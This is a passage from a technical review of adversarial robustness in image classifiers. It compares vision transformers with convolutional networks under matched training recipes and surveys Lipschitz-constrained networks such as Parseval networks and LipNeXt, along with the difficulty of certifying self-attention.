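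The same seven-step attack fooled the ViT on every image when it used the ViT's own gradients, so the low transfer rate is not evidence that the ViT itself is robust. The transfer rate also depends on how the attacker makes the examples. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, report that an attack called momentum integrated gradients (MIG) transfers between CNNs and ViTs far better than PGD does. MIG averages gradients over copies of the image that range from nearly black to full brightness, and accumulates the result over many steps.

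### Adversarially trained models as a source of attacks

Awad and colleagues asked whether adversarial training changes how well attacks transfer. They adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255 and took the standard versions mostly from public collections. They tested transfer from four small source networks (three CNNs and a ViT) to eight larger targets (seven CNNs and a ViT), using both versions of each network. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on adversarial examples made with MIG at 16/255.

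| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Examples from adversarially trained sources did more damage to both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on whole objects and their parts instead of texture, so a change that disrupts these features in one network also disrupts them in others. Their evidence is a set of maps showing which pixels matter most to a network. These maps illustrate the idea but don't test it.

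An adversarially trained network could seem safe if researchers tested it only with adversarial examples made using standard networks. The adversarially trained targets kept 48% accuracy against those examples at a perturbation budget of 16/255, but direct PGD attacks at only 5/255 reduced all 36 adversarially trained models to 13% accuracy or less.

Adversarial examples still transferred less well between families than within them. When both networks were adversarially trained, the target's accuracy was 9.02% for attacks from CNNs on CNNs and 11.95% for attacks from the ViT on the larger ViT. If the published averages weight every pair equally, accuracy must average about 22% across the ten pairs that cross between families. Adversarial training therefore reduces but does not eliminate the differences between the families' weaknesses, although the figure for ViTs comes from a single pair.

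The ViTs lost their earlier lead in these adversarially trained models. Under PGD at 2/255, ViT-B/16 had 36.4% accuracy and a ResNet of almost exactly the same size had 39.7%. Awad and colleagues describe the training protocols as identical, but the CNNs were trained with stochastic gradient descent and early stopping, while the ViTs were trained with the Adam optimiser for a fixed 300 epochs and with different image preprocessing. Differences in training could explain the 3-point gap, just as they could explain the ViTs' earlier lead.

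## Transformers and convolutional networks under equal training

The first comparisons of vision transformers (ViTs) and convolutional networks (CNNs) were hard to interpret because the networks were trained differently. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that researchers had compared a ResNet-50 of about 25 million weights with a ViT-B of about 86 million, and that the two differed in training data, schedules and augmentation. Several groups then tried to make the training equal, but their first results seemed to conflict, partly because "equal" can mean the same recipe for both networks or the best recipe for each.

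### A matched pair

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a ViT of about 22 million weights. They trained both for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone, and the models reached almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. The optimisers and augmentation still differed. The ResNet used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and no heavy augmentation. DeiT-S used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and three heavy augmentations, without which it overfits: RandAugment, which distorts images at random; MixUp, which blends two images; and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another.

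After this standard training, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 0.001, and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. The transformer led by 4 points, compared with the 27-point lead of a pretrained ViT-B/16 over a ResNet in the tests by Shao and colleagues. With perturbations of up to 4/255, DeiT-S and ResNet-50 both had 0% accuracy.

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially with one-step attacks at 4/255. The ResNet trained normally, but DeiT-S ended with only about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. They attributed this to the combination of heavy augmentation and adversarial changes, which made the images too hard to learn. When they increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, DeiT-S reached about 44%.

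| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S (GELU) | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The middle row shows that the activation function accounts for the transformer's entire 9-point advantage between the first and last rows. Networks can use GELU without self-attention, and smooth activations had already helped ResNets in experiments by Xie and colleagues. The remaining difference under AutoAttack is about five of the 50,000 test images. A result this close is partly luck, since Bai and colleagues report only one run of each network, and a second run would probably change both figures by more than that.

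Using either network's recipe for both would not have been fairer, because the network it came from would have won or tied. DeiT-S trained with the ResNet's optimiser and light augmentation had 59.9% clean accuracy and 31.9% under PGD, level with the ReLU ResNet and 8 points below the GELU one. DeiT-S's optimiser, AdamW, made the ResNet's adversarial training collapse, and its heavy augmentation made the training unstable.

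### Patch attacks and shifted data

The transformer DeiT-S was more robust than ResNet-50 to an attack that pastes up to four textured patches over at most 10% of the image, but changing the ResNet's data augmentation removed this advantage. With standard training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy under the attack and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Adding CutMix, which also covers parts of images during training, raised the ResNet's accuracy to 49.1%, and adding RandAugment as well raised it to 52.4%.

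The transformer kept its advantage only on shifted data, meaning images that differ from the training set in ways no attacker chose. Bai and colleagues used three such datasets: difficult natural photographs (ImageNet-A), photographs with noise, blur or simulated weather (ImageNet-C), and photographs with their texture replaced (Stylized-ImageNet).

| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
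|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

Better training closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A and more than half of it on the other two. Bai and colleagues also tried to transfer the transformer's behaviour to a convolutional network by distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. A ResNet-50 that learned from DeiT-S scored only 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S that learned from a ResNet-50 scored 10.9%. This is fairly good evidence that the architecture matters for shifted data. It isn't direct evidence about adversarial examples, since the two networks did equally well on those.

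### A benchmark with a different answer

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, also aligned the training settings but came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained 49 networks from 15 families on ImageNet and found that transformers and MLP-Mixers were more robust than CNNs to adversarial changes but less robust to natural ones such as blur.

| | Bai and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
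|---|---|---|
| Networks | DeiT-S and ResNet-50 | 49, including ViT, DeiT, Swin, Mixer and ten CNN families |
| Epochs | 100 | 100 |
| Augmentation | heavy for DeiT-S, light for ResNet-50 | light for all |
| Optimiser | AdamW for DeiT-S, SGD for ResNet-50 | AdamW for transformers and Mixers, SGD for CNNs |
| L-infinity budgets | 0.001 and 4/255 | 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255 |
| Accuracy counted over | all test images | images classified correctly before the attack |
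| Main adversarial comparison | adversarial training | standard training |

The two studies conflict on adversarial examples mostly because of a difference in training. Tang and colleagues ranked networks with standard training, and on such networks Bai and colleagues also found the transformer ahead at a tiny perturbation budget. Bai and colleagues claim parity for adversarially trained networks, which Tang and colleagues did not include in their ranking.

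Counting only the images each model classified correctly exaggerates the transformers' lead, but they still lead when all images are counted. At the smallest budgets, ViT-B/16 stayed correct under every attack in the benchmark on 22.3% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 9.6% for a wide ResNet-101. The ViT's clean accuracy was only 66.7%, so it stayed correct on 14.8% of all images. The wide ResNet's share of all images would be at most 9.6%, even if its clean accuracy were perfect.

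Which architecture was more robust also depended on the attack and the perturbation budget. ViTs beat ResNets under AutoAttack but lost to them under FGSM. Under PGD, DeiTs beat ResNeXts (a CNN family related to ResNets) at 0.5/255 but lost to them at 2/255. This reversal is weak evidence that ResNeXts are more robust, because these networks have almost no robustness left at 2/255. In the combined test at the middle budgets, ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 0.06% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. If a network seems to do better than this under PGD alone, the reason may be that the attack is weak.

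Swin was again the exception among transformers. Like a CNN, it reduces resolution in stages, and its results resembled a CNN's. It did better than the plain ViTs on natural noise and worse under attack, which fits the low AutoAttack scores that Shao and colleagues had measured for it.

The two groups disagree about natural noise for a different reason. On ImageNet-C their ResNet-50s had almost the same error, 57.9 and 58.6 (the second converted from a scale on which higher is better), but their transformers differed widely, with 48.0 for DeiT-S and 70.0 for ViT-B/16 trained with light augmentation. When Tang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with a recipe designed for transformers, its clean accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.1% and its ImageNet-C error fell to 58.5, about the same as the ResNet's. Adding dropout alone lowered that error nearly as much. Tang and colleagues' main comparison was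 therefore between well-trained CNNs and transformers that lacked the regularisation they need.

That shortage of regularisation may also explain why adversarial training improved clean accuracy for some models in the benchmark. When half of each training batch consisted of adversarial examples, ViT-B/16's clean accuracy rose from 66.7% to 70.0% and Mixer-B/16's from 62.6% to 68.3%, while CNNs lost clean accuracy. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial training for transformers and Mixers. But with the better recipe, the ViT's clean accuracy fell slightly, from 75.1% to 74.7%, even though the adversarial examples were much weaker. The earlier gain probably came from adversarial examples substituting for the missing augmentation.

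### Light augmentation for robust transformers

Bai and colleagues made adversarial training work for DeiT-S by introducing heavy augmentation gradually. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) asked whether adversarial training needs heavy augmentation. They worked mostly with XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares feature channels instead of patches. After standard training, XCiT-S had 82.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.0% for a ResNet-50. After adversarial training with the usual transformer recipe, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 28.70%, compared with 35.51% for the GELU ResNet-50.

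To find out what was wrong, they trained 32 small models on 100 ImageNet classes, trying all sixteen combinations of the three heavy augmentations used for DeiT-S and a fourth that erases random rectangles. Robust accuracy was 3.84 points higher with none of the four than with all of them, and the most robust models also had the best clean accuracy. The final recipe keeps only cropping, flipping and colour changes, increases the perturbation budget gradually at the start of training, and uses larger weight decay.

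On the full ImageNet, this recipe raised XCiT-S by 13.1 points, to 41.8%, which moved it from 7 points below the GELU ResNet-50 to 6 points above it with no change to the architecture. Debenedetti and colleagues found a likely reason. Large-scale adversarial training is limited to a few attack steps per image, and throughout training those steps were more effective against a ViT trained with the light recipe than against one trained with the usual recipe, so the network learned from stronger examples.

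*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* presents its result as a case for transformers, but the recipe also helped a modern convolutional network. The paper's ConvNeXt-T reached 44.4% robust accuracy, about 3 points more than XCiT-S, a transformer of about the same size. ConvNeXt borrows features from transformers, including a first layer that cuts the image into separate patches, fewer activation functions and GELU.

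### Separating attention from layout

ConvNeXt and ViT differ in how they handle resolution, as well as in using convolution or attention. A ViT keeps the coarse resolution of its 16 × 16 patches throughout, while a ConvNeXt starts from 4 × 4 patches and reduces resolution in stages. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) includes an intermediate network, the isotropic ConvNeXt, which has the ViT's 16 × 16 patches and constant resolution but replaces self-attention with a convolution that filters each channel separately.

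They also replaced the single layer that cuts the image into patches with a convolutional stem, a series of small overlapping convolutions that each halve the resolution. The stem has four of these layers in the ViT and the isotropic ConvNeXt and two in the ordinary ConvNeXt, and it hardly changes the number of weights.

Every network was trained adversarially with perturbations of up to 4/255 and two attack steps per image. The columns of the table add three changes to the recipe, one at a time: starting from a network already trained normally on ImageNet, using heavy augmentation, and training for 300 epochs instead of 50. The figures are accuracy under AutoAttack.

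| Network | Basic recipe | + standard training first | + heavy augmentation | + 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
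| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Comparing the ViT with the isotropic ConvNeXt is the closest thing to a direct test of self-attention against convolution under adversarial training. The two are never more than 0.7 points apart with the usual patch layer, but the ViT leads by 1 to 2.5 points with a convolutional stem.

The layout matters more. The ordinary ConvNeXt, with its finer patches and resolution that falls through the network, beats the isotropic version by 3 to 8 points when both have the patch layer. Comparing only ConvNeXt-T with ViT-S would have made this advantage seem to come from convolution.

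Changing the training recipe from the first column to the last raises every network's score by 11.5 to 13.7 points, more than the gap between any two networks in a column. The recipe can also change the networks' ranking. After standard training as a first stage, the ViT with a convolutional stem is 2 points ahead of the ConvNeXt with one. Heavy augmentation puts the ViT 3.5 points behind, because ConvNeXt gains about 5 points from it and the ViT gains nothing in 50 epochs.

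These results partly reconcile the conflicting advice about augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues were right that heavy augmentation does harm at the start of adversarial training, and Singh and colleagues could not train a ConvNeXt with it from random weights. But heavy augmentation becomes usable once the network has learned to classify clean images. More data doesn't explain the benefit of training on clean images first, since that stage used the same ImageNet images, and starting from a network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k brought no further gain.

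The convolutional stem improved robustness under adversarial training, although Shao and colleagues had found that feeding a ViT from a ResNet made it less robust under standard training. A standard-trained network can use the stem to pick up fragile fine detail, whereas adversarial training penalises reliance on such detail. The gain also agrees with the ResNet experiments of Peng and colleagues, in which networks with overlapping input patches were more robust than those with separate ones.

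### Attacks in other norms

Singh and colleagues trained only against L-infinity attacks but also measured accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 2 and L1 attacks with a budget of 75. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. The table gives the results for the longest training.

| Network | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
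| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

For ConvNeXt-T, the stem adds 1 point in the norm used for training and about 10 in each of the other two. The best CNN in the table is more robust than the best ViT in L-infinity but less robust in L2 and L1, so the ranking depends on the norm even for a carefully matched pair.

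Singh and colleagues found that raising the resolution at test time increased robust accuracy, although the theory of random networks predicts that an L-infinity attack with a fixed budget does more damage to larger images. Adversarial training probably limits the gradient enough for the extra detail to help more than it hurts, as it did for the photographs Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used.

### Small networks side by side

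All the networks in the next table learned from ImageNet's 1.3 million training images alone. The groups didn't all use the same test images, so gaps of about a point mean little.

| Network | Weights | Adversarial training | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ReLU | 25 million | light augmentation | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50, GELU | 25 million | light augmentation | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | 22 million | heavy augmentation, introduced gradually | 35.5% |
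| XCiT-S | 26 million | heavy augmentation | 28.7% |
| XCiT-S | 26 million | light augmentation | 41.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | light augmentation | 44.4% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 23 million | standard training first, then heavy augmentation | 48.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 29 million | standard training first, then heavy augmentation | 49.5% |

The two XCiT-S rows use the same architecture with different training recipes, and they differ by 13 points. A modern CNN and a transformer differ by 1 to 3 points when each has a recipe that suits it. The activation function is the only architectural choice here with an effect close to that of the recipe, at 9 points, and either family can use a smooth one.

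### The most robust ImageNet networks

By February 2025, more than half of RobustBench's 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models were transformers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* gives AutoAttack results for 17 of these models and for the ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L that were also on the list. It also gives results for a ResNet-101 and a ViT-B from ARES, another robustness benchmark. All the models were tested on the same 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255, so their results are easier to compare than results from separate papers. The table groups most of the networks by size. Entries with several figures show results for networks of the same architecture trained by different groups.

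| Weights | CNNs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| 23–29 million | ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem 50.1% | ViT-S with convolutional stem 49.5%; XCiT-S 43.1% |
| 45–46 million | ResNet-101 42.2% | XCiT-M 47.0% |
| 87–89 million | ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem 58.5% | ViT-B with convolutional stem 56.0%; plain ViT-B 49.7%; Swin-B 38.8%, 53.1%, 57.7% |
| 104 million | Redesigned wide ResNet 49.6% | XCiT-L 49.6% |
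| 197–198 million | ConvNeXt-L 60.1%; with convolutional stem 60.5% | Swin-L 55.5%, 61.4%, 62.3% |

The three Swin-B networks each have 87.8 million weights, but their robustness varies by 19 points. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), one of the first works devoted to robust training recipes for transformers, introduced the least robust of the three. The newest Swin-B is within a point of the best ConvNeXt-B, but the 2022 model is 20 points below it, so comparing only those two would make CNNs seem much more robust than transformers.

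The fairest comparison of large networks is between the ConvNeXt-L with the ordinary patch layer and the most robust Swin-L. They are almost the same size, and both were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW, strong augmentation and three attack steps per image. The transformer leads by 2.2 points, or 22 of the 1,000 images. A difference that small could disappear with another sample of images or another training run, and only one trained copy of each network is available.

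Model size has a clearer effect. ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem rises from 50.1% at 29 million weights to 60.5% at 198 million, with most of the gain coming before 89 million. The table's 7.5-point gap between the ARES ViT-B and ResNet-101 does not show a difference between architecture families, because the ResNet has half as many weights and was trained on a shorter schedule.

The leading networks also have similar layouts. ConvNeXt and Swin both reduce resolution in stages and mix information mostly between neighbours, ConvNeXt by convolution and Swin by attention within small windows. Swin looked less robust than plain ViTs after standard training but is more robust than them after adversarial training. The plain ViTs' lack of locality may have helped against perturbations smaller than one step in pixel value, but it isn't necessary for robustness at 4/255.

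### Robust networks and human judgement

High robust accuracy doesn't determine how a network classifies images that are far from ordinary photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested this with two CNNs (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). An image generator produced 1,008 pictures designed to make two of the networks confidently choose different classes, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two classes.

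Each network matched people's answers 49% to 51% of the time on pictures aimed at it, no better than guessing. The majority vote of other participants matched a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. On pictures aimed at other networks, the networks' match rate rose to between 65% and 72%. On those pictures, the ResNet-101, the least robust of the four, matched people's answers more often than either transformer did. So the networks with the highest robust accuracy were not the ones whose categories were closest to human ones. Two networks per family are too few to show that CNNs generally match people better than transformers do.

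### A theory of adversarially trained attention

The experiments leave open why attention should make so little difference after adversarial training. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse a simplified case that offers one possible reason. Each image consists of $M$ patches. One contains a signal, $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$ depending on the class, and the others contain random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The network has one layer of self-attention followed by a fixed linear output:

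$$f(X)=\frac1M\sum_{l=1}^{M}\mathrm{softmax}\big(x_l^\top W_Q W_K^\top X^\top\big)\,X\,W_V w_O .$$

Here $x_l$ is patch $l$, the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce the queries, keys and values, and $w_O$ is the output vector. The attacker may move each patch by an L2 distance of at most $\tau$. The outcome depends on how $\tau$ compares with the length of the signal, $\|\mu\|$, and with the width $d_h$ of the attention layer:

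- If $\tau$ is below about $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$, training proceeds much as it would without an attacker. Attention learns to favour the patch with the signal.
- If $\tau$ is larger than that but still smaller than the signal, the attack cancels the updates that would teach attention to tell signal from noise. Every patch keeps a weight of about $1/M$.
- If $\tau$ is larger still, the guarantee fails, because an attacker who can move a patch by the length of the signal can erase it.

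In the middle case the softmax no longer depends on the image, and the network reduces to

$$f(X)\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M} x_j\cdot(W_V w_O),$$

a linear classifier applied to the average patch. It can still be robust. In both of the first two cases, Zhang and colleagues prove that the network fits its training data under attack and that its robust error on new images is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-C\,\frac{(\|\mu\|-\tau)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

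for some constant $C$, which is their bound rewritten in terms of the noise level. The attacker in effect shortens the signal by $\tau$. An attack half as long as the signal divides the exponent by four, so a bound of $e^{-20}$ on clean images becomes $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. Losing attention does have a cost. For a signal of given strength, reaching a training loss of 0.01 takes on the order of a hundred times as many training images in the second case as in the first.

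If something similar happens in real ViTs, strong adversarial training would weaken the feature that distinguishes them from CNNs, which would fit the near-tie between ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt. This link is speculative because the theory assumes a fixed number of patches, a signal that fills exactly one of them, and far more dimensions than training images. It also leaves out position embeddings and the fully connected blocks between attention layers, and it includes no convolutional network for comparison. Earlier theorems gave similar guarantees for linear classifiers and two-layer networks without attention.

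### Massive activations in both families

Other evidence suggests that CNNs and transformers may become robust in a similar way. Massive activations, first described in large language models, are a handful of values inside a network that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports them in a ResNet-18, two small ViTs, a language model and a fully connected network with shortcut connections. In each, they appeared together with a rise in robustness, long after clean accuracy had levelled off.

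The proposed mechanism is geometric. A ReLU unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ switches on or off where $w\cdot h+b=0$, and the distance from a hidden vector $h$ to that boundary is

$$\frac{|w\cdot h+b|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Suppose $w$ has length 1, one entry of $h$ is 500, and the unit's weight on that entry is 0.1. That entry alone contributes 50 to the distance, so a small change to the other entries can't switch the unit. Shortcut connections carry the large value to later layers, where it has the same effect. The network is then exactly linear over a larger region around the image. Sotoudeh and Thakur had similarly found fewer linear regions around images in networks trained to resist attacks.

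To test the mechanism, Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest activations of a small ViT to zero. The share of predictions left unchanged by an attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%, and the number of unit boundaries near each image rose by about 30%. Zeroing four random activations instead had almost no effect. The test doesn't fully isolate the mechanism, because zeroing the largest activations also lowered the ViT's clean accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%. Earlier work on language models showed that massive activations act as fixed biases, and that zeroing them damages the network generally, while replacing them with their average value does little harm. A large linear region also doesn't guarantee robustness, since a steep linear function is easy to attack.

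In the ViTs, the large values appeared in early layers and persisted, while in the ResNet-18 they grew gradually from layer to layer. When the researchers removed the shortcut connections, the large values still emerged early but mostly did not reach later layers. If the mechanism does contribute to robustness, it may depend more on the shortcuts that ResNets and transformers share than on the choice between convolution and attention.

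## Other architectures

Some architectures allow a proof of robustness because their layers limit how fast the output can change with the input. The evidence for other new designs comes mostly from standard attacks that the testers did not adapt to those designs, and a failed attack does not prove that a network is robust.

### A guaranteed distance to the decision boundary

Suppose a classifier turns an image $x$ into a vector of class scores $F(x)$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ in the L2 norm. A perturbation $\delta$ then moves the vector of scores by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The attacker gets the most out of that movement by lowering the top score and raising the runner-up by equal amounts. If the vector moves a distance $r$, each of these scores changes by $r/\sqrt2$, and the gap $g$ between them shrinks by $\sqrt2\,r$. The label can't change while $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$ is smaller than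 $g$, which gives a certified radius of

$$R=\frac{g}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With a gap of 0.5 and a constant of 1, the radius is about 0.35, so no perturbation with a smaller L2 norm can change the label. For a CIFAR-10 image, that radius also covers every L-infinity perturbation of up to about 1.6/255. Certifying the usual L2 radius of 0.5 would require a gap of 0.71.

A large gap between the top two class scores does not make a network robust if a small change to the input can change the scores a lot. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 classified it with a gap of 10.2, but an L2 change of about 0.07 closed the gap. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a gap of only 0.34, but its certified radius was about 0.24, meaning that no smaller L2 change could alter its classification.

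Ordinary fully connected and convolutional networks have Lipschitz constants too, but the product of the layers' constants is usually far too large to be useful. With AlexNet's product of about 790,000, a gap of 10 would guarantee a radius of only 0.000009. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would multiply both the gap and the constant by 100, so the radius would stay the same.

A certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so a misclassified image can also have one. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\epsilon$. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

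### Parseval networks

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested penalising the layers' Lipschitz constants in 2013. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, turned the idea into a training method that keeps weight matrices close to orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so all its singular values are 1. After each ordinary training step, the method applies the update

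$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^\top W,$$

which changes a singular value $s$ to $s+\beta s(1-s^2)$. Values above 1 shrink and values below 1 grow.

A ResNet's shortcut connections add each block's input to its output, which can double the Lipschitz constant at every block and so multiply it by 1,024 over ten blocks. Parseval networks take a weighted average of the input and output instead.

The method can be applied to both fully connected and convolutional layers, and Cisse and colleagues tested it on both. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 2,048 units resisted attack better when trained with the method than with weight decay. On CIFAR-10, they did as well as adversarially trained networks. The next table gives the accuracy of wide ResNets under FGSM, with perturbation size measured as the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image.

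| Data and network | Clean | Perturbation of 1% | Perturbation of 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.63% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.28% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, adversarial training | 95.49% | 86.75% | 84.87% |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval, adversarial training | 96.08% | 86.89% | 84.53% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.70% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.72% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
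| CIFAR-100, ordinary, adversarial training | 79.23% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval, adversarial training | 80.19% | 58.86% | 39.56% |

Without adversarial training, the constraint helped at both sizes and didn't lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helped much more, and adding the constraint to it made almost no difference. On CIFAR-100 at the larger size, the combination was 12 points worse than adversarial training alone.

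The attack was probably too weak to measure robustness well. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 67% accuracy under perturbations that were almost large enough for people to notice, which is implausibly high for a network with standard training. The adversarial training also used one-step attacks, which can produce networks that resist FGSM but fail completely against PGD.

Parseval networks do not offer a certificate either. With the paper's CIFAR setting of $\beta=0.0003$, one update only reduces a singular value of 2 to 1.998, and the next training step can push it back up. Brau and colleagues note that repeating the update until the matrix is exactly orthogonal would take too much computation, so the method keeps the Lipschitz constant low without strictly bounding it.

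### Building the limit into the layer

Later designs enforce the limit exactly. In one approach, the optimiser adjusts free parameters $\theta$, and a fixed formula converts them into a weight matrix that can't stretch any vector. One such formula is the matrix exponential $\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$, which always gives an orthogonal matrix. In the 2 × 2 case, this matrix is a rotation, with its angle set by $\theta$. For a convolution, designers can apply such a formula separately at each spatial frequency, using the same Fourier transform that Szegedy and colleagues used to compute singular values.

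Activation functions matter here for a different reason than in adversarial training. ReLU can move two vectors closer together, since it maps both −1 and −3 to 0. In a network whose layers can't increase distances, later layers can't restore the lost distance, so the final gap between scores is smaller. Anil and colleagues therefore introduced GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups and so preserves the length of the vector. They proved that networks built with it can approximate any function with a suitably bounded Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Murari and colleagues showing that ReLU networks with shortcut connections can do the same. Both results cover only networks with a single output.

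Training must also produce large gaps, because a network with a constant of 1 and tiny gaps has correct but useless certificates. A common loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \sqrt2\,L\epsilon-M\big),$$

where $M$ is the true class's score minus the highest other score. It reaches zero once the image has a certified radius of $\epsilon$.

This pressure lowers clean accuracy. In another common loss, raising the temperature setting increases certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that Lipschitz networks have often underfitted even CIFAR-100 and done much worse on ImageNet. Most had no more than 32 million weights, and making them larger soon stopped helping.

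More training data helps these networks, as it helps adversarially trained ones. Brau and colleagues cite gains of up to 8% in certified accuracy from training on generated images. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

### A network of rotations and shifts

LipNeXt uses neither convolution nor attention. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter applied to a single channel, with the image wrapped around at the edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image. A blurring filter doesn't increase distances, but it flattens fine patterns, which brings images that differ in those patterns closer together.

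LipNeXt therefore mixes information between positions only by shifting. Each layer multiplies the features at every position by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some features one position left, right, up or down, and leaves the rest in place. Repeating this over many layers combines information from distant parts of the image, much as a stack of small convolutions does. The optimiser moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, using a short approximation of the matrix exponential, and corrects the accumulated error once per epoch.

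The design scales to between one and two billion weights. Hu and colleagues report higher clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and ImageNet. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 rose by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. That radius is small compared with the L-infinity budget of 4/255 used to test adversarially trained networks, because a change of length 1, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph, alters each colour value by about 0.66/255.

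### Why self-attention is harder to certify

Unlike convolutional and fully connected layers, a standard self-attention layer has no Lipschitz constant. It computes attention weights by multiplying the input by itself, so the output can change faster and faster as the input values grow.

Take three patches with one feature each, whose values are $0$, $c$ and $-c$, and set all the learned weights to 1. The first patch matches all three equally, so its output is their average, which is zero. If its value rises by a tiny amount $t$, the attention shifts towards $c$ and away from $-c$, and the output rises by about

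$$\frac{2c^2+1}{3}\,t .$$

The factor is 67 for $c=10$ and 6,667 for $c=100$, and it has no upper limit. Pixel values are bounded, so a vision transformer's sensitivity on real images is finite, but there is no fixed constant for each layer to multiply together.

Researchers have replaced the dot product in transformer attention with a squared distance or a cosine similarity, both of which make it possible to bound how much the output changes when the input does. With squared distances, however, the bound gets looser as the number of patches grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider the modified transformers more useful for stabilising training than for certification. The architectures therefore differ in how much robustness people can prove, but adversarially trained transformers and convolutional networks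 are about equally hard to attack.

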